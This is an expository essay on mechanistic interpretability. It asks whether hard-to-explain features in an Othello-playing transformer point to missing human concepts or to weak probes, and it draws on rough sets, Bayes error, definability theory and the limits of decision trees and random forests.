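# Missing Human Concepts or Weak Probes: Why Some Learned Features Resist Explanation

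## Features, concepts and probes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between input and output. A common way to find out what one of them tracks is to list properties of the input and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the number from those properties. If the probe predicts well and is simple enough to read, it also serves as an explanation. Poor predictions are harder to interpret because they have more than one possible cause.

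In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello on a 6×6 board. Zhang tried to explain individual quantities inside the network using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, and found both an easy case and a hard one in the same layer. The quantity N3534 is active almost exactly when an opponent's piece is on square 8, and a probe that checks only this fact predicts it with an F1 score of 0.959, where 1 is perfect. Another quantity, N6674, was harder to predict. A decision tree, which can chain up to ten yes-or-no questions, reached 0.818, and a random forest, which averages a hundred such trees, reached 0.863.

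The 700 facts may leave out whatever N6674 responds to, in which case no predictor could use them to predict its response. Or the facts may suffice, and both the tree and the forest were too weak to combine them. Zhang favors the first explanation because the forest hardly improved on the tree. Whether that inference is sound matters because the first explanation calls for looking for a new concept, possibly one that no human has named, while the second calls for training a stronger predictor.

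### What counts as a feature

A transformer turns each item of its input (a piece of a word, or a move in Othello) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier items, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each item separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. The MLP contains neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a nonlinear function to it. Zhang's network has 128 numbers in its residual stream and 512 neurons in each of its six layers.

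A feature is a quantity computed inside a network, such as one neuron's activation. Much of the literature uses the word more narrowly. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) treats features as interpretable activation patterns, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions in its activation space. In either of these narrower senses, an unexplainable feature is nearly a contradiction in terms, so the broader, neutral sense is safer for asking why some features resist explanation.

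Single neurons are often hard to explain because they respond to several unrelated things. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another also fit, but they interfere, since a vector of length 1 along any one of them has a component of −0.5 along each of the others. In 128 dimensions, a great many nearly perpendicular directions fit, with much less interference between them. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. But a neuron corresponds to one fixed axis of the space, so when there are more meaningful directions than axes, each neuron responds partly to several of them.

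Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a vector of activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, entry i of the dictionary takes the value

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions d_i:

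x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

The simplest training objective is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x). The first term penalises error in reconstructing x as x̂, and the second keeps most f_i(x) values at zero. Researchers can then try to explain each feature f_i.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) feed it the input of an MLP and train it to reproduce the MLP's output, so the error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². A transcoder entry therefore describes part of what a layer computes, while an SAE entry describes something present in the activations at one point.

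N3534 and N6674 are both transcoder entries, although Zhang calls them neurons. The transcoder's dictionary has 8,192 entries for a vector of 128 numbers. In the layer that holds these two entries, only 896 ever became active, about 30 at a time. Zhang also trained the dictionary in an unusual way, by inserting it into the transformer and training it on the transformer's errors in predicting the next move, plus a penalty on the number of active entries.

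The distinction between neurons and dictionary entries is not always sharp. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for language models and found many entries whose weights nearly match those of a single neuron. These entries are a minority of each dictionary but account for roughly half of its activity in late layers. It is unclear whether this result carries over to a small Othello network.

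### Concepts and vocabularies

The word "concept" needs a definition that does not depend on what a network has learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study of DeepMind's self-taught chess program, defines concepts as "user-defined functions on network input". Formally, a concept is a mapping c from the input space to the real numbers. The paper's simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are graded, such as a score for how freely a side's pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took many concepts from the published code of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves.

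A concept in this sense is a fact about the position, and its value is the same at every layer and every stage of training. We can therefore ask whether a given network represents it. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of something a model has learned to represent. That definition suits their survey, but using it here would assume the answer to that question.

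The functional definition also has a problem. McGrath and colleagues allow a concept to be any function of the position, and N6674 is itself a function of its input. Someone could copy the relevant part of the network, call it a concept, and predict N6674 perfectly. Their description excludes this by adding that people specify the function beforehand and that it captures a piece of knowledge about the domain, though "captures a piece of knowledge" is somewhat vague.

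A vocabulary is the fixed list of concepts offered to a probe. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used 320 yes-or-no concepts for the standard 8×8 board. For each of the 64 squares, these cover whether it is mine, yours or empty, whether the last move was there, and whether the last move flipped the disc on it. Zhang's list is longer, although the board is smaller, because it adds concepts such as earlier moves, the directions in which discs flipped, the phase of the game and counts of legal moves. Any such list is a guess about what might matter, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a fixed set of concepts can miss new representations the model has formed.

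### Two directions of probing

An explaining probe takes concepts as its input and predicts a feature. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron, first described by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that responds when a player has just moved on A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs. An explaining probe for this neuron receives the board state and the last move, and if it works, it should learn the conjunction of those three facts.

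A reading probe predicts a concept from activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the 512 numbers in an Othello network's residual stream to predict whether a given square, such as E6, was empty, black or white. In most of the literature, "probe" without qualification means a reading probe.

When a reading probe fails, either the activations carry no information about the concept or the probe cannot extract it. Li and colleagues found that linear probes, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of board squares wrong, while a nonlinear probe did far better. This suggested that the linear probes were too weak. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then reported that linear probes succeed when the concept changes from "black" to "mine", which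 defines colour relative to the player whose turn it is. Either a stronger probe or a better-chosen concept could therefore fix the same failure.

What follows deals mainly with the explaining direction, because a gap in human vocabulary would show up there as a feature nobody can predict.

### Scoring a probe

For a feature that is either on or off, each prediction falls into one of four categories. In this invented example, a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 board positions, and a probe gives the following results.

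| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts active | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Probe predicts inactive | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the probe's "active" predictions that are right: 90/120 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the feature's active positions that the probe catches: 90/100 = 0.90. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

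F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.818,

which happens to be the tree's score on N6674. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. A probe with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for features that are rarely active: the probe in the table is right 96% of the time, but one that always predicts "inactive" is right 90% of the time and explains nothing.

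F1 depends on how common the active cases are in the sample. If the probe from the table kept the same rates of hits and false alarms but was tested on equal numbers of active and inactive positions, its F1 would rise from 0.82 to 0.93, because there would be fewer false alarms relative to hits. Zhang balanced the numbers of active and inactive examples before fitting the trees, so the thesis's scores would probably be lower if active positions were only as common as they are in real play. F1 is also just one of many metrics; *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) collects 18 metrics and evaluations from 19 studies.

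Swapping prediction and truth leaves F1 unchanged because it only exchanges precision and recall. So for a single on/off concept and a single on/off feature, the explaining and reading directions give the same score. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses F1 this way, matching each of 768 chess facts of the form "this piece stands on this square" to the single feature that fits it best. The two directions can give different scores once a probe can combine several inputs.

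Most features also have a strength, which an on/off score throws away. R-squared keeps it. Write a for the feature's actual values, p for the probe's predictions and ā for the average of the actual values. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σ(a − ā)².

R-squared is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. Singh and colleagues fitted trees to the raw activations of MLP neurons and got an R-squared above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

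R-squared and F1 measure different things, so comparisons between them mislead. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 0, 2 and 6 at four positions, and a probe predicts 0, 0, 4 and 4. The probe gets the on/off pattern exactly right, so its F1 is 1, but its R-squared is 1 − 8/24, or 0.67. Zhang compares an R-squared of about 0.8 for raw neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 for dictionary entries and concludes that superposition largely explains the neurons' lower ceiling. Some of that gap could come from the change of metric.

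Neither score shows that the network uses the feature. To show that, a researcher has to interfere with the feature. Zhang switched off the nine features in N3534's layer that concern square 8, a group to which N3534 belongs by its rule. At one point in one game, this raised the probability of a particular move from 0.02% to 7.37%. The move would be legal only if there were no opponent's piece on square 8. Switching off an unrelated feature changed nothing.

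### Othello as a test case

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that it flanks opposing discs, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of them lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the flanked discs flip to the player's colour. In the sample game in World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on C4, which flanks the white disc on D4 against the black one on E4 and turns it black. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

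The Othello networks in these studies receive only the list of moves. But the moves and the rules together determine the board exactly, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, so "an opponent's piece stands on square 8" is a function of the input in the required sense, and a short program can compute it without error. Language has no comparable test. To check whether a feature for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge fires only on text about the bridge, Templeton and colleagues had to ask another language model to grade passages on a scale from 0 to 3. In an earlier project that Feldhus and Kopf describe, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 307,200 neurons and then tried to predict the neurons' activations from those descriptions. Only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or better. A low score in such a setting may mean a missing concept or a weak predictor, but it may equally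 mean a bad description or a bad grader. Othello rules out the last two explanations because a program can label each board exactly.

Zhang narrowed the range of possible concepts further by training the network on random legal games. The network had no strategy to learn, so the vocabulary needed no strategic concepts. Zhang concedes that a game with a handful of rules provides little evidence about how many of a language model's features could be explained in the same way.

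Even these simple rules produce fairly complex concepts. For example, a player may move to the corner A1 if it is empty and if, along the row, column or diagonal, it is followed by a run of one to six opposing discs and then one of the player's own. Three directions and six possible lengths give eighteen patterns, any one of which is enough. A vocabulary that only describes individual squares, like most of the one Singh and colleagues used, includes every component of "A1 is legal" but has no entry for the concept itself.

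## What it means for a concept to be missing

Zhang labels N6674 "Feature Insufficient", meaning that the 700 facts do not capture whatever it responds to. That could be true in four ways. The facts may lack information that the network has. They may contain the information, but only a very long formula can compute the feature from them. People may have a suitable concept that nobody put on the list. Or no person may have such a concept. These cases need different remedies, and only the first is independent of the choice of probe.

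### Information the vocabulary lacks

The description V(x) of an input x is the list of values (c₁(x), …, cₙ(x)) of all n concepts in the vocabulary. A same-description pair is two inputs x and x′ with V(x) = V(x′) but f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the feature. A probe receives only the description, so it makes the same prediction for both inputs and gets at least one of them wrong. If such pairs exist, the vocabulary lacks information about the feature, and a stronger probe does not help.

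Othello has such pairs because different move orders can lead to the same board. Zhang numbers the squares of the 6×6 board from 0 to 35, row by row, and the game used in all the thesis's intervention experiments opens with 13, 7, 8. Black's move to 13 turns the white disc on square 14 black, White's move to 7 turns it back, and Black's move to 8 turns it black again. If Black plays the same two moves in the opposite order, the game opens with 8, 7, 13. The disc on 14 still changes colour on each move, and both games reach the same position, with Black on 8, 13, 14, 15 and 20, White on 7 and 21, and White to move. The same continuations are then legal in both games.

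How soon the two games become indistinguishable depends on the vocabulary. With board facts alone, they are indistinguishable as soon as the boards match, after the third move. This matters for features that researchers have found. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists dictionary entries in an Othello network that respond to the square just played and the disc it flipped. After the third move, the square just played is 8 in one game and 13 in the other, so an entry for "the last move was 8" would differ between two identical boards. The vocabulary of Singh and colleagues includes the last move and its flips, so it distinguishes the games after move three but not after a shared fourth move. Zhang's list includes up to six recent moves and facts about which squares have appeared in the game so far. If the games continue identically,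 all the facts that Zhang describes agree by the tenth move.

A feature that is active whenever Black opened on 13 would still differ. A transformer could compute it, since it receives the whole move list in order. Zhang reports no such feature, and it would have no obvious use in a network that only predicts legal moves.

Because Zhang's games are random, we can calculate how much error this one coincidence would cause. Black has four possible opening moves, White has three replies to 13, and Black then has four moves, so a random game opens with 13, 7, 8 with probability 1/48. By symmetry, 8, 7, 13 is equally likely. Half of the games that pass through the shared position therefore opened on 13, and nothing in the vocabulary distinguishes them from the other half. Any probe for "Black opened on 13" is therefore wrong in at least about 2.1% of games from the tenth move on. Other move orders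 that lead to shared positions can only increase this error.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for graded features. Two different histories will almost always produce activations that differ at least slightly, so nearly every shared description would yield a pair. Researchers have to set a threshold or weight pairs by the size of the difference. Sparse dictionary entries are easier because they are exactly zero on most inputs.

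### Rough sets

Pawlak (1982) developed a mathematical theory of this situation in *Rough sets*. One inspiration came from databases, according to *The Evolution of Rough Sets 1970s* (Marek, Orłowska and Düntsch, 2025). If several objects share all the properties in a table, those properties are not enough to distinguish them, or to precisely define a set that contains only some of them.

Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, set out the definitions. Start with a finite set U of objects and a set B of attributes. Two objects are indiscernible relative to B if every attribute in B has the same value for both. This relation divides U into classes, and B(x) is the class that contains x. For any subset X of U,

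- the lower approximation of X contains every x whose class B(x) lies entirely inside X;
- the upper approximation of X contains every x whose class B(x) overlaps X;
- the boundary region is the upper approximation minus the lower one.

X is definable from B exactly when the boundary is empty, which means X is a union of whole classes. Otherwise X is rough.

To apply this to probing, let the objects be board positions with their histories, let the attributes be the concepts in the vocabulary, and let X be the set of positions where the feature is active. Every position in the boundary then belongs to a same-description pair. Suppose 45 out of 100 positions have descriptions under which the feature is always active, 45 have descriptions under which it is never active, and 10 have descriptions under which it is active half the time. The lower approximation has 45 members, the upper has 55,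 and the boundary has 10. Pawlak and Skowron would say that the feature depends on the vocabulary to degree 0.9, the share of positions outside the boundary.

They also define a rough membership function,

μ(x) = |B(x) ∩ X| / |B(x)|,

which is the share of x's class that belongs to X. (Their printed formula has |X| in the denominator, but this looks like a misprint, since the properties they list for μ require |B(x)|.) It is 1 in the lower approximation, 0 outside the upper one, and strictly between 0 and 1 in the boundary. Pawlak and Skowron note that we can read it as a conditional probability: how likely the feature is to be active, given the description. This is the quantity we need to calculate the lowest error any probe could reach.

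### Three sources of error

Let η(v) be the probability that an on/off feature is active when the description is v. If every mistake costs the same, the best possible predictor answers "active" when η(v) is above 1/2 and "inactive" when it is below. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this the Bayes optimal predictor. It is wrong with probability η(v) or 1 − η(v), whichever is smaller, so its average error is

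R* = E[min(η(V), 1 − η(V))].

This is the irreducible error. In the example with 100 positions, 90 contribute no error and the other 10 have η = 1/2, so R* = 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. No probe that uses this vocabulary can get below 5% error, however large it is or however much data it is trained on.

Real probes usually do worse. A researcher picks a class G of predictors, such as all decision trees up to depth ten, and a training procedure then finds one member ĝ of that class using limited data. Write R(g) for the error of a predictor g on new inputs, and R_G for the lowest error that any member of G can reach. Adding and subtracting R_G and R* gives

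R(ĝ) = R* + (R_G − R*) + (R(ĝ) − R_G).

The first bracket is the approximation error. It cannot be negative, because R* is the minimum over all functions of the description, and it is positive when G contains nothing as good as the best predictor. The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from too little data or a search that misses the best member of G. It cannot be negative either, because ĝ belongs to G. Suppose R* = 5%, the best possible depth-ten tree is wrong 8% of the time, and the trained tree is wrong 12% of the time. The approximation error is then 3 percentage points and the estimation error is 4.

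Reducing one part of the error often increases another. A lookup table with a separate answer for every description has no approximation error, but it needs examples of every description. Similarly, as Freiesleben points out, a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, but this only shows that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them. Adding a concept to the vocabulary can split classes of indiscernible inputs but never merge them, so R* stays the same or falls. However, the probe then has more possible rules to choose between, so its total error may rise even when the new concept is relevant.

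An experiment measures only the total error. Two probes that use the same vocabulary have the same R*, so the difference between their total errors reflects only approximation and estimation error. That difference can be small even when R* = 0, if both probes are weak in similar ways.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for F1. The 100 positions contain equal numbers of active and inactive cases. A probe that answers "active" for all ten ambiguous positions finds all 50 active cases with 5 false alarms, so its F1 is 100/105, or 0.952, which is the best any probe can do. For N6674, ambiguous descriptions split evenly between active and inactive cases would have to cover about 32% of a balanced sample to limit the best possible probe to the forest's F1 of 0.863. That is possible, but Zhang reports no same-description pairs for N6674, and searching for them would be a more direct test.

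For graded features, the usual measure is squared error. The best prediction is then the feature's average value given the description, and R* is the average variance among inputs with the same description. If a feature takes the values 0 and 6 equally often under one description, the best prediction is 3 and the squared error there is 9. The highest R-squared any probe can reach is 1 − R*/V, where V is the feature's total variance.

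### Concepts nobody listed

People may already have the concept that would explain a feature, even if the researcher did not include it among the candidates. Räz (2023) discusses this problem for network dissection in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. Network dissection matches the image regions that most strongly activate a neuron with regions that an image-labelling system has marked as, say, "airplane". The labelling system has a fixed set of concepts, so the method cannot detect any others. Räz connects this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation from a limited set may be false, because the true one may not be in the set.

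Stability is an example from Othello. A disc is stable if no continuation can flip it. Corner discs are always stable, because no line runs through a corner with squares on both sides. Stability is a strategic concept, so it is not on Zhang's list, but *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) looked for it in another Othello network. The paper paired each board with a map of its stable squares and checked, for every sparse autoencoder feature and every square, how well the feature's activation separated stable from unstable cases. By Zhang's account, some features tracked stability.

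If Zhang's network had a feature for whether a disc can ever flip, the 700 facts would not list it, but they would determine its value. That value depends only on the board and whose turn it is, and the facts fix both. There would therefore be no same-description pairs, and R* would be zero. "Black opened on 13" is also a familiar idea that nobody listed, but its R* is above zero. So we cannot tell which part of the error a concept causes just from its absence from the list.

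A concept can be missing from the list even when the score is high. For Zhang's entry N4349, the rule that all four corners and three of the edges are full has an F1 of 0.993. Zhang interprets N4349 as a detector for the end of the game, and it is active only at the last step. If that interpretation is right, full corners and edges are only a good proxy for the concept that matters. Räz raises a similar worry that an image network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

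### Concepts nobody has

Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had concepts about hunting that nobody understands today. The claim that no person has a concept applies only to a particular time, so it is weaker than the claim that no person could ever have it.

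The term "missing concept" is awkward because we have defined concepts as functions that people have specified, so a concept nobody has is not yet a concept. Räz similarly classes anything in a network that humans cannot comprehend as non-conceptual content, while Freiesleben speaks of non-human concepts. Either wording works as long as we distinguish what people have no concept for yet from what they could not have a concept for.

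An Othello example has to be abstract, because anyone who could describe a specific one would already have the concept. Suppose a feature is active on some boards and not on others, and strong players who study thousands of examples of each still can't sort new boards better than chance. Freiesleben ties having a concept to being able to judge fairly competently whether it applies, so by that standard the players lack this concept.

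The feature could still be a function of the board alone. A sufficiently powerful probe could then predict it perfectly from the contents of the squares, which are the most ordinary concepts in the game. A probe can therefore score well on a feature that is new to humans. A low score is not evidence that a feature is new, so showing this requires a different kind of evidence.

### Formulas too long to read

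The board determines both stability and the players' unnamed pattern, but nobody can easily write down how. We can measure how well a written rule predicts an entry, as with Zhang's N1700, which responds near the end of the game. A rule requiring at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves predicts it with an F1 of 0.959. Both conditions are on Zhang's list.

If the vocabulary described only individual squares, it would still determine the number of discs. The four centre squares are never empty, so "at least 28 discs" means that at least 24 of the other 32 squares are full. To express this with "and", "or" and "not", we could list every set of 24 of those squares, which gives 10,518,300 clauses with 24 conditions each. Legal play rules out some of these sets, so a formula that only has to be right on reachable boards could be shorter, though probably still far too long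 to read. A decision tree of depth ten cannot verify the condition, because it checks at most ten squares before answering. If we add the number of discs to the vocabulary, the condition becomes a single test.

McGrath and colleagues note that chess concepts developed over centuries often can't be expressed simply in terms of the board. They also distinguish whether information is present from whether it is available. An image encrypted with a reversible cipher keeps all its information, but we can no longer see what it shows. Similarly, a vocabulary can specify a feature completely and still be of no practical use for explaining it.

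Logicians distinguish between determining something and defining it. A vocabulary determines a feature if there are no same-description pairs. It defines the feature if some formula built from its concepts always gives the feature's value. Definability implies determination. According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, the study of the converse goes back to Alessandro Padoa in 1900. Padoa's method shows that a term is not definable from others by finding two interpretations of a theory that agree on all the other terms but differ on this one. A same-description pair applies the same idea to inputs. Evert Beth's *On Padoa's method in the theory of definition* (1953) proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". As *Beth's theorem and Craig's theorem* puts it, if a theory fixes the extension of a symbol (the set of things it applies to) given the extensions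 of the other symbols, then the theory implies an explicit definition of that symbol.

If a finite list of yes-or-no facts determines whether a feature is active, we don't need Beth's theorem to show that the feature can be defined in terms of those facts. We can write out every description under which the feature is active and join them with "or". For 700 facts, there are up to 2⁷⁰⁰ descriptions, or about 5 × 10²¹⁰. Only a tiny fraction of these can occur in a game, but the definition would still be too long for anyone to use.

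A vocabulary can also easily determine a feature without explaining it. For example, a vocabulary of about a thousand facts of the form "the move on turn t was to square s" determines every feature in Zhang's network, because the network computes all of them from the move list. With this vocabulary, N6674 would have no same-description pairs and an R* of zero, yet we would understand it no better than before. If anything were still missing, it would be a short definition of N6674.

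But how short a definition can be depends on what we allow in it. "At least 28 discs" takes millions of the simple clauses above, while a linear probe, which can add up its inputs, only has to count the full squares and compare the total with 28. A researcher who uses shallow decision trees might report that the vocabulary lacks a concept of disc count, while one who uses linear probes on the same squares would find nothing missing. In the error decomposition, the tree's failure is approximation error, which comes from the probe. So when the vocabulary already determines a feature, "the vocabulary lacks a useful concept" and "the probe is too weak" can describe the same failure.

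Pawlak and Skowron suggest making the trade-off explicit by choosing rules that balance the size of the description against the number of misclassified objects. A researcher could then decide whether a new concept is worth adding by measuring how much it shortens the rules needed for a given accuracy. This would be sensible, but the answer would depend on which kinds of rule the researcher permits. By contrast, R* depends only on the feature, the vocabulary and how often each input occurs, so of the four ways in which a concept can be missing, only a lack of information holds for every probe.

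## What makes a probe weak: linear models, decision trees and random forests

A probe can predict a feature badly for three reasons, even when the vocabulary determines the feature completely. The probe's class of functions may contain no good match for the feature, which makes the approximation error high. The training procedure may miss a good match, or the sample may be too small to distinguish a good match from a function that fits by chance. Either of these makes the estimation error high.

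### How a decision tree chooses its questions

To train a decision tree on an on/off feature, we start with all the training examples in one group. We try every concept in the vocabulary as a yes-or-no question and split the group using the one that best separates examples where the feature is on from those where it is off. We then split each new group the same way, and so on. The groups that the tree splits are its nodes, and the final groups are its leaves. For a new input, we follow the answers down to a leaf and predict whichever outcome was more common among the training examples there.

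A common way to measure how well a question separates the examples is Gini impurity. If the feature is active in a share p of a group, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if all the examples agree. The gain from splitting a group t into L and R is

gain = i(t) − q_L i(L) − q_R i(R),

where i is the impurity and q_L and q_R are the shares of t's examples that go to each side. Suppose the feature is active in half of all examples, and a concept also holds in half of them. If the feature is active in 90% of the examples where the concept holds and 10% of the rest, both new groups have an impurity of 0.18, so the gain is 0.32.

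Picking the question that leaves the fewest wrong predictions can miss useful questions. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives an example with ten cases, eight of which belong to the same class. One question puts five of the eight in a group of their own, so half the data needs no further questions. But the majority class is the same in both groups as before, so the number of errors stays at two and the question appears worthless. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. For measures of this kind, the gain is zero only if both new groups have the same mix of classes as the old one.

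The procedure is greedy: it picks the best question at each step without considering what could follow. A complete search is impractical because finding the smallest tree that fits the data best is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. In the experiments that Louppe cites, looking a few questions ahead took more computation and usually produced shorter trees, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

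Each additional split lowers the training error or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure needs a stopping rule. Deep leaves contain few examples, which makes the majority label in each leaf unreliable. A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, so 10,000 training examples would give an average of about ten per leaf. Limiting the depth reduces this estimation error, but a limit of ten also excludes every function that needs more than ten yes-or-no questions.

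### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two concepts A and B is true when exactly one of them holds. Suppose A and B are independent and each holds half the time, so the four combinations are equally common.

No linear classifier gets all four combinations right. A linear classifier computes a score w_A·A + w_B·B + t and predicts "active" when the score is positive. The scores for "only A" and "only B" add up to w_A + w_B + 2t, and so do the scores for "both" and "neither". A perfect classifier would need this sum to be positive for one pair and zero or negative for the other, which is impossible. The rule "A or B" gets three of the four combinations right, so the best possible accuracy is 75%, however much data we collect.

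A tree of depth two can be exact by splitting on A and then on B. But the greedy procedure gains nothing by starting with either. The feature is active in half of the examples where A holds and in half of those where it does not, so splitting on A alone does not help predict it. Once the tree has split on A, splitting on B separates the examples perfectly.

If A and B are the only concepts in the vocabulary, the tree will still find the answer, provided it doesn't stop when the first split doesn't help. This is much less likely with a larger vocabulary. Suppose there are 700 concepts, all independent and each true half the time. Until the procedure happens to test A or B, it is effectively choosing concepts at random. In a tree of depth ten, only about 2.6% of paths test one of them early enough to make use of the other, and the tree is right about 51% of the time. A tree with just two levels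 of questions could give the exact answer, so nearly all of this error comes from the search. Looking one question ahead would solve the problem, but it would require comparing 244,650 pairs of concepts at the first node alone.

The gain is exactly zero only because B holds half the time. If B held in 30% of cases, the feature would be active in 70% of the examples with A and 30% of those without it, so A would be an obvious first question. This kind of failure is therefore probably less common in real data than the example suggests.

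Exclusive-or does come up naturally in Othello, though. A disc is "mine" if it is black and Black is to move, or if it is white and White is to move. Whether a disc is black is therefore the exclusive-or of whether it is mine and whether White is to move. This would explain why linear probes did so much better on "mine" than on "black".

### What a random forest adds

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Running the same greedy procedure on the same examples would give the same tree every time, so a forest needs some randomness. The standard version, which Leo Breiman published in 2001, has two sources of randomness.

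Each tree is trained on its own resample of the data, made by drawing N times at random from the N training examples and putting each example back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. At each node, the procedure picks the best question from a random subset of the concepts. The subset size is often the square root of the number of concepts, which is about 26 for a vocabulary of 700.

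To see what averaging achieves, imagine training a probe many times, with a fresh sample and fresh random choices each time. For a given input, the bias is the distance between the average prediction and the best possible one, and the variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the irreducible error plus the squared bias plus the variance. Louppe shows that a forest has exactly the same bias as one of its randomised trees. Its variance is

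ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M,

where σ² is the variance of a single tree, M is the number of trees, and ρ is the correlation between the predictions of two trees that share a training set but not their random choices. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred trees reduce the variance to 0.307σ², and no number of further trees can bring it below 0.3σ².

A forest therefore helps mainly when the sample is small. A single tree depends heavily on which examples it was trained on, and averaging trees trained on different resamples makes the prediction more stable. Considering only a random subset of concepts at each split lowers ρ, but it also increases the bias, because the most useful concept is often left out. Louppe simulated this trade-off with ten variables, five that summed to the target and five that were irrelevant. With training sets of 50 examples and forests of ten trees, the error was lowest when each split considered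 eight of the ten variables. With far fewer candidates, the bias grew by more than averaging could make up for.

Averaging can also help with the other two weaknesses. Trees that start from different questions are less likely to make the same greedy mistake, and an average of depth-ten trees can be a function that no single depth-ten tree could compute. Neither benefit is guaranteed, though. In the exclusive-or example with 700 concepts, the random subsets make things worse, because after testing A, a tree can test B only if B is among the 26 candidates. Fewer than 0.5% of paths in a forest's trees would use both concepts, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary greedy tree.

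### Majority and parity

Suppose a feature is active when at least 11 of 21 squares are full, and each square is full half the time, independently of the others. As with the disc count above, a linear probe can compute this exactly. A tree of depth ten checks at most ten squares, which is never enough to determine whether the feature is active. The best such tree predicts that the feature is active when most of the squares it has checked are full, and it is right 73.5% of the time. Checking the squares in a different order doesn't help, because they are interchangeable.

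A forest can do much better. In an idealised forest, each tree checks its own random ten squares, has unlimited training data, and outputs the exact probability that the feature is active given the contents of those squares. As the number of trees grows, their average output approaches 0.547 when 11 squares are full and 0.453 when 10 are full. The average is further from 0.5 for all other totals, so a large enough forest classifies every position correctly. A hundred trees get about 99% right.

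The average vote of 0.547 is still far below the feature's actual value of 1. Averaging has removed the variation between trees but not the bias. The bias does no harm under F1, which depends only on whether the vote is above 0.5, but the same forest would score much lower on R-squared.

Parity is harder for trees to detect. Suppose a feature is active when an odd number of 11 squares are full, again with each square full half the time. A depth-ten tree checks at most ten squares on the way to a leaf, so at least one unchecked square can still make the total odd or even. The feature is therefore active exactly half the time in every leaf, and the tree's accuracy is 50%. Louppe compares voting in a forest to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each voter is independently right with a probability above 1/2, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. If that probability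 is exactly 1/2, adding voters doesn't make the majority more accurate.

A forest's average vote has zero correlation with this feature, whatever its trees predict. Within each leaf, a tree's vote is constant and the feature is active half the time, so the tree's votes are uncorrelated with the feature, and so is their average across trees. This applies to the average before we round it to a yes or a no, and the rounded vote can be right more than half the time. For example, if eleven trees each check a different square and vote "odd" when it is empty, their majority is right on 1,276 of the 2,048 possible patterns, or 62.3%. But training would not lead to this particular set of trees, because each is right only half the time on its own and no split has any gain except by chance.

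Yet the facts are sufficient here, because the 11 squares determine the feature. The forest still doesn't improve on the tree at all, so this case is a counterexample to Zhang's inference that the facts are insufficient when a forest hardly improves on a tree.
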